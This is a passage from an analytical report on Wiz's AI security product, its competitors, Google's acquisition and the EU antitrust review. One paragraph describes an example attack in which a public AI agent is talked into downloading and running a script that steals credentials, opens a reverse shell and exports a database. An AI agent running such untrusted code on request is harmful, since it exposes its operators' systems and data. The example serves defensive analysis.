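In November 2026, Wiz's home page listed three agents: Red for attacking, Blue for investigating alerts and Green for repairs. That month, eSecurity Planet reported the launch of a Wiz agent for finding hidden AI risks. It sounds closest to the Red Agent, so it may be an extension of Red or a fourth agent.

### Detecting attacks as they happen

Runtime detection covers what an agent does after deployment. Wiz combines AI-APP's monitoring of the model, the machine and the cloud account.

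In Wiz's example, an attacker asks a public agent to download a script and run it. The request may look harmless, and a guardrail that reads only the prompt can't detect what the script contains. Blocking all such requests would also stop legitimate work. Once the script runs, it tries to collect credentials and open a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the machine. Someone in the cloud account then asks AWS which identity the credentials belong to, exports a database to outside storage and looks up web addresses known to be malicious. Wiz connects these events in a single alert.

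Wiz tags the machines, identities and programs that belong to AI systems, so an alert can show that an AI agent tried to retrieve credentials. A general monitoring tool would show only that a program tried to. The tag helps investigators decide where to look first, but it doesn't prove an attack, since some agents need credentials for their normal work.

Other signs appear earlier, such as an alert in the sample report about someone checking which Bedrock models an account can use, in a pattern that Wiz had seen in previous attacks. A thief who has just obtained a key might do this before running up a bill, but so might a developer, so an analyst would have to look at who made the request.

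### What Wiz can block and what it only reports

Wiz's clearest power to block software comes before it goes live. According to Google Cloud, Wiz Code can stop any software build that breaks the customer's security policy.

Wiz's own account of runtime detection, which describes alerts and investigations, suggests that it does much less to block attacks on a running AI system. It flags a suspicious prompt but doesn't claim to stop the prompt from reaching the model. Other companies' products do the blocking. For instance, Wiz can check that an Amazon Bedrock guardrail is on, but Amazon's guardrail does the filtering. When Wiz wrote in November 2025 of an "automated response" for agents, it meant fixes or tickets sent through tools such as Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to assign work to staff. A ticket is a sensible response to a missing guardrail, but the script in Wiz's example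 could finish exporting the database before anyone opens the ticket.

Wiz goes further on its home page, saying that its context lets teams use AI to "stop attacks in real-time", but it doesn't explain there what stops them. Google is more specific about its wider set of defences. It says that continuous monitoring feeds data into the Security Graph and that automated hunts, triggered with the help of its threat intelligence, isolate threats in real time (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*). Wiz is one part of that system, so the claim doesn't show that a customer who buys only Wiz can cut off an attack on an AI agent.

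## Competitors, Google's ownership and reception

### Where rivals look for AI

Wiz's rivals all promise to find a company's AI, but they look in different places. Palo Alto Networks, Orca and Microsoft scan cloud accounts and code, as Wiz does. CrowdStrike is strongest on employees' computers, Cisco monitors network traffic, and Upwind monitors running programs. Some smaller specialists test the models themselves.

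The cloud platforms have become hard to tell apart. Palo Alto Networks' *Dissecting Shadow AI to Illuminate Hidden Footprints in Your Workloads* (2026) gives the example of a container that can read sensitive data and includes an AI library with a known flaw. Wiz used almost the same example when it launched its own product. Unlike Wiz, Palo Alto lists running virtual machines that actively use AI separately from those that only have AI packages installed. This would help a team decide what to check first, because installed software may sit unused for years, but Palo Alto doesn't explain how it recognises active use.

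Orca's newest features look for software that employees build with AI tools such as Lovable, Replit and Bolt. Catugal reported in *Orca adds tools to spot AI-built apps in the cloud* (2026) that Orca searches for traces these tools leave behind, including installed packages, the identities attached to code changes, and DNS records (entries that connect a web address to a server) linked to the tool's own infrastructure. Through a partnership, Wiz can run its scans inside Lovable, according to CRN's *5 Big Google Cloud Security And Wiz Announcements At Next 2026*. Orca's method covers more tools and doesn't need their makers to cooperate, while Wiz's can show flaws where the employee is working. Both would probably miss an application that someone builds elsewhere with a personal account and never connects to the company's systems.

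Orca also checks whether someone has disabled an AI agent's approval controls, and it lets customers trace code to the coding agent or model that wrote it.

CrowdStrike has the advantage on laptops because its monitoring software already runs on customers' computers, where it has detected more than 1,800 AI apps. Its shadow AI service also covers the cloud and online software, and collects prompts, answers and agent activity. CrowdStrike's experts then compare the results with the customer's list of approved tools. Wiz says that browser-based AI tools need separate governance. A company mainly worried about staff pasting documents into chatbots would therefore get more from CrowdStrike, though it would have to accept a record of what its employees type.

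Cisco examines network traffic to find models in data centres and clouds, and to find external AI services that a company's applications call. From the same dashboard, a security team can start a vulnerability test of a model or add rules to the guardrails that protect it. Wiz leaves guardrail filtering to other products. Upwind's strength is runtime scanning, though Wiz has narrowed Upwind's lead with its own sensor.

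Some of the specialists are partners as well as rivals. Wiz imports test results from TrojAI and Pillar Security, for example, so a company might buy one of them alongside Wiz. Hackread's *Understanding Wiz's Approach to Securing the AI Supply Chain* also names Protect AI, which tests models before release, and Cyera and BigID, which focus on data.

According to Hackread's comparison, every rival lacks something that Wiz has. It is unclear whether Wiz paid for the article, though Hackread credits the main image to Wiz. At least one of the article's criticisms no longer holds. Hackread claims Orca can't connect weaknesses into attack paths, but according to Catugal, Orca now feeds its findings about AI agents into its attack path analysis.

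### The $32 billion purchase

Wiz turned down a $23 billion offer from Google in 2024, according to the technology news site Techzine. In March 2025 the companies agreed on $32 billion, making Wiz Google's largest acquisition, according to Reuters' *Google secures EU antitrust approval for $32 billion Wiz acquisition* (2026). Google also offered a break-up fee of $3.2 billion in case the deal failed.

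Google completed its acquisition of Wiz on 11 March 2026 and announced it that day (Google, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that handled the antitrust work, confirms the date in *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026).

Wiz became part of Google Cloud but kept its brand. Google promised, as it had when it announced the agreement a year earlier, that Wiz's products would continue to work on AWS, Azure and Oracle Cloud. Techzine reported that Wiz's ability to operate independently across clouds was an essential condition in the negotiations.

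### Can a cloud provider inspect its competitors' clouds?

Customers let Wiz see in detail what they run on AWS and Azure, which both compete with Google, now Wiz's owner. Critics feared that Google would use Wiz to draw customers to its own cloud and would learn about its competitors from Wiz's data.

CISPE, a trade body for cloud providers, raised both concerns with the European Commission, as Crofts and Hirst reported in *Google-Wiz draws cloud industry opposition in Europe* (2026). CISPE has an interest in the matter because cloud providers compete with Google. Four campaign groups made a similar case in *Google’s Wiz Deal Could Become a Trojan Horse in Europe’s Cloud* (Jennings, Lavin and colleagues, 2026). One of them, the Balanced Economy Project, said the deal could give Google "unprecedented access to rival cloud environments" and urged the Commission to block it if necessary.

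The European Commission approved the deal without conditions on 10 February 2026. It concluded that customers would have several credible alternatives if Google bundled Wiz with its other products or if Wiz stopped working with other clouds (*Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz*). Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, pointed out that Google has a smaller share of cloud infrastructure than Amazon or Microsoft. The Commission also concluded that Wiz's data about rival cloud providers is not commercially sensitive and that other security companies can generally obtain it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears $32b Google-Wiz merger, saying rivals not threatened* (2026).

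These findings are about harm to competition, but customers have other concerns. The approval had no conditions, so it doesn't oblige Google to keep supporting AWS or Azure. If Google stopped, a customer could move to Orca or Palo Alto but would have to set up its connections and rules again. A bank with thousands of machines on AWS may well care that a list of their flaws is held by a company that would like to sell it cloud services, whether or not the list is commercially sensitive for Amazon.

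Google and Wiz intend to combine some of their data. D'Souza of Google Cloud and Belfiore of Wiz (2026) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that joining Wiz's cloud data with Google's, which they said includes "90% of the world's browsers", would greatly improve threat detection. They described Wiz's data as "sanitized" but didn't explain what that involves or whether customers can opt out. Better detection is a plausible benefit, since an attack often leaves traces in more than one place. But Google's promise to support every cloud leaves open how it may use the data.

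Google's record on supporting other clouds is good so far. Wiz has added support for agent platforms from Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce as well as Google's own. *Google Cloud Next 2026*, a report on the event by the analyst firm Forrester, described Wiz's "multicloud roots" as intact. Nearly six months after the deal closed, Wiz counted 300 integrations with other companies' products, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Google in AI.

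Microsoft was in this position before Google. Its Defender for Cloud has checked AI on AWS, a competing cloud, since 2024. But unlike Defender's customers, who knew who owned it when they signed up, many of Wiz's customers chose it when it was an independent company.

Google is retiring the Enterprise edition of Security Command Center, which overlaps with Wiz. The Enterprise edition covers Google Cloud and other clouds, while the Premium edition is for Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Google Security Command Center (SCC) H2 2025 Product Release Summary* (2026). Google Cloud's *Deprecations and shut down features* schedules the Enterprise edition for shutdown on or after 21 May 2027, when its customers will move to Premium by default. Foresite's *SCC to Wiz Migration Brief* (2026) states that Google recommends switching to Wiz and Google's SecOps software instead. Foresite has a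 stake because it offers the migration, and Google's shutdown notice doesn't mention Wiz.

Google is retiring the edition that worked on every cloud, so it has a strong reason to keep Wiz working on all of them. But if Foresite is right about the recommendation, Google is also encouraging customers to buy two of its products together, a mild form of the bundling that critics expected.

The integrations that Google announced in November 2026 are harder to judge. Google now feeds data from its continuous monitoring of workloads into Wiz's Security Graph. Pogorelec also described new controls for AI agents on Google's Gemini platform, its Kubernetes service, Cloud Run and the new Agent Compute Engine, all Google environments. One feature, still in preview, also lets agents identify themselves to services on AWS and Azure without permanent keys.

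None of this reduces what Wiz offers customers on AWS or Azure, but Wiz could become less neutral even if Google keeps its promises. If Wiz receives better data from Google's cloud than from the others, it will find more problems there, and customers will have a security reason to move to Google. The best way to check is to compare how soon and how fully Wiz supports each provider's new services.

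### Customers and user reviews

In its March 2026 announcement, Google said 50% of the Fortune 100 were Wiz customers, and by November Wiz claimed more than 65%. If both figures use the same method, Wiz's share of large companies has kept growing under Google, so the change of owner has not driven them away overall. The figures cover buyers of any Wiz product, so they don't show how many use AI-SPM.

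In its post about the first six months, Wiz said that nearly 90% of its customers use "AI‑powered security features". These features use AI to do security work, such as investigating alerts, and a customer can use them without running any AI of its own, so the figure doesn't show how many customers use AI-SPM. The post also reported that the number of AI workloads scanned and protected by Google Cloud's security platform had risen more than 45% in a quarter. This figure is more relevant to AI-SPM, but Wiz gave no starting number, and the total would also rise if existing customers ran more AI.

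Wiz selects the customer quotes on its home page, and they are mostly about its security agents. The most informative is from Emil Vaagland, head of product security at Vend, who says the Red Agent caught critical flaws in access controls that traditional testing and a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws) had missed. He doesn't say whether any of the flaws were in AI systems. Customers at Redis and ZS praise the Blue Agent for explaining alerts and saving analysts' time.

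User reviews are also very positive. G2's *Compare Google Cloud Security Command Center and Wiz* gives Wiz 4.7 out of 5 from 750 reviews, and Wiz's home page showed 916 reviews by November 2026. More than half of the reviews in G2's comparison came from large companies. Security Command Center scored 4.2, but from only nine reviews, so the difference in scores means little.

Wiz cites its G2 awards to claim that customers rate it "#1 in cloud and AI security". Several of those awards are for usability, fast implementation and good customer relations. This is consistent with Wiz's ability to scan an account without installing anything, but these awards don't measure how many of a company's AI agents it finds. The star rating also covers Wiz as a whole, so it gives equal weight to reviewers who have never used the AI inventory.

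### Analysts and practitioners

Analysts have mostly commented on Wiz's strategy. Forrester discussed Wiz's place in Google Cloud, and Montenegro discussed how the agent features fit the Security Graph. When Orca launched its new features, Grace Trinidad of IDC supported its approach, arguing that discovery has to begin with what AI-built applications leave behind. Her argument favours any product that works this way, including the parts of Wiz that search code and cloud accounts, but she wasn't comparing the two companies.

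Chris Hughes, who runs the security firm Aquia, assessed AI-SPM a month after its launch in *Wiz Extends Security Posture Management to Safeguard AI Technology, Configurations* (2023). He called it "a promising offering" and thought the inventory would help because security leaders struggle to find out what AI their organisations use. He worked from Wiz's announcement and didn't report testing the product.

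Hughes may also have read too much into the announcement. He wrote that the data security features could keep sensitive data from flowing to unauthorised AI services, but at launch Wiz said only that the features found sensitive training data and checked who could access it.

### Price and scope

Wiz has a reputation for being expensive, partly because its chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, encouraged it. Contrary Research's *Wiz* (2024) cites him as saying in 2023 that Wiz was "usually priced higher than any other product". In March 2024, its listed plans on Amazon's software marketplace ranged from $24,000 to $114,000, and other customers negotiated a quote with the sales team. These prices are more than two years old and don't list AI-SPM separately. Because AI-SPM is part of the larger platform, its cost could be very different for an existing customer than for a company that wants only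 an AI inventory.

Hackread says that Wiz doesn't cover model governance, fairness reviews, model poisoning or bias, or regulatory compliance. It is right about fairness and bias, which configuration checks can't assess, and largely right about governance. Wiz lets a team mark a technology as approved or unwanted, but someone else has to decide what the company should use AI for and who is responsible for the results.

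The other two items are too sweeping. Wiz can find training data that is open to poisoning, but it can't detect whether anyone has tampered with it. Contrary Research counted more than 100 built-in compliance frameworks in Wiz as of March 2024. A company can use them to check its cloud settings against a standard, but that is only part of compliance.

### What a test would have to measure

Customer counts, star ratings and awards don't measure how completely Wiz detects a company's AI or how many of Wiz's alerts are false. Wiz cites a benchmark score of 90.9% on CyberGym, but that score is for Atlas, an AI system for scanning code, not for the AI inventory.

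A direct test would need a cloud account whose contents the testers already know. Suppose they plant 200 models, agents and MCP servers, and Wiz lists 180 items, of which 160 are real. Wiz has found 80% of the planted items, and about 11% of its list is wrong. Testers could also check the alerts by trying each reported attack path and investigating the ones that fail.

The result would depend heavily on what the testers planted, so the test should include the cases that are hardest to discover, such as a home-made chatbot or an agent in a region without logging. A prospective customer could try this on a small scale, since G2 lists a free trial. The customer could also run Orca or another rival on the same account to look for real agents that Wiz had missed.
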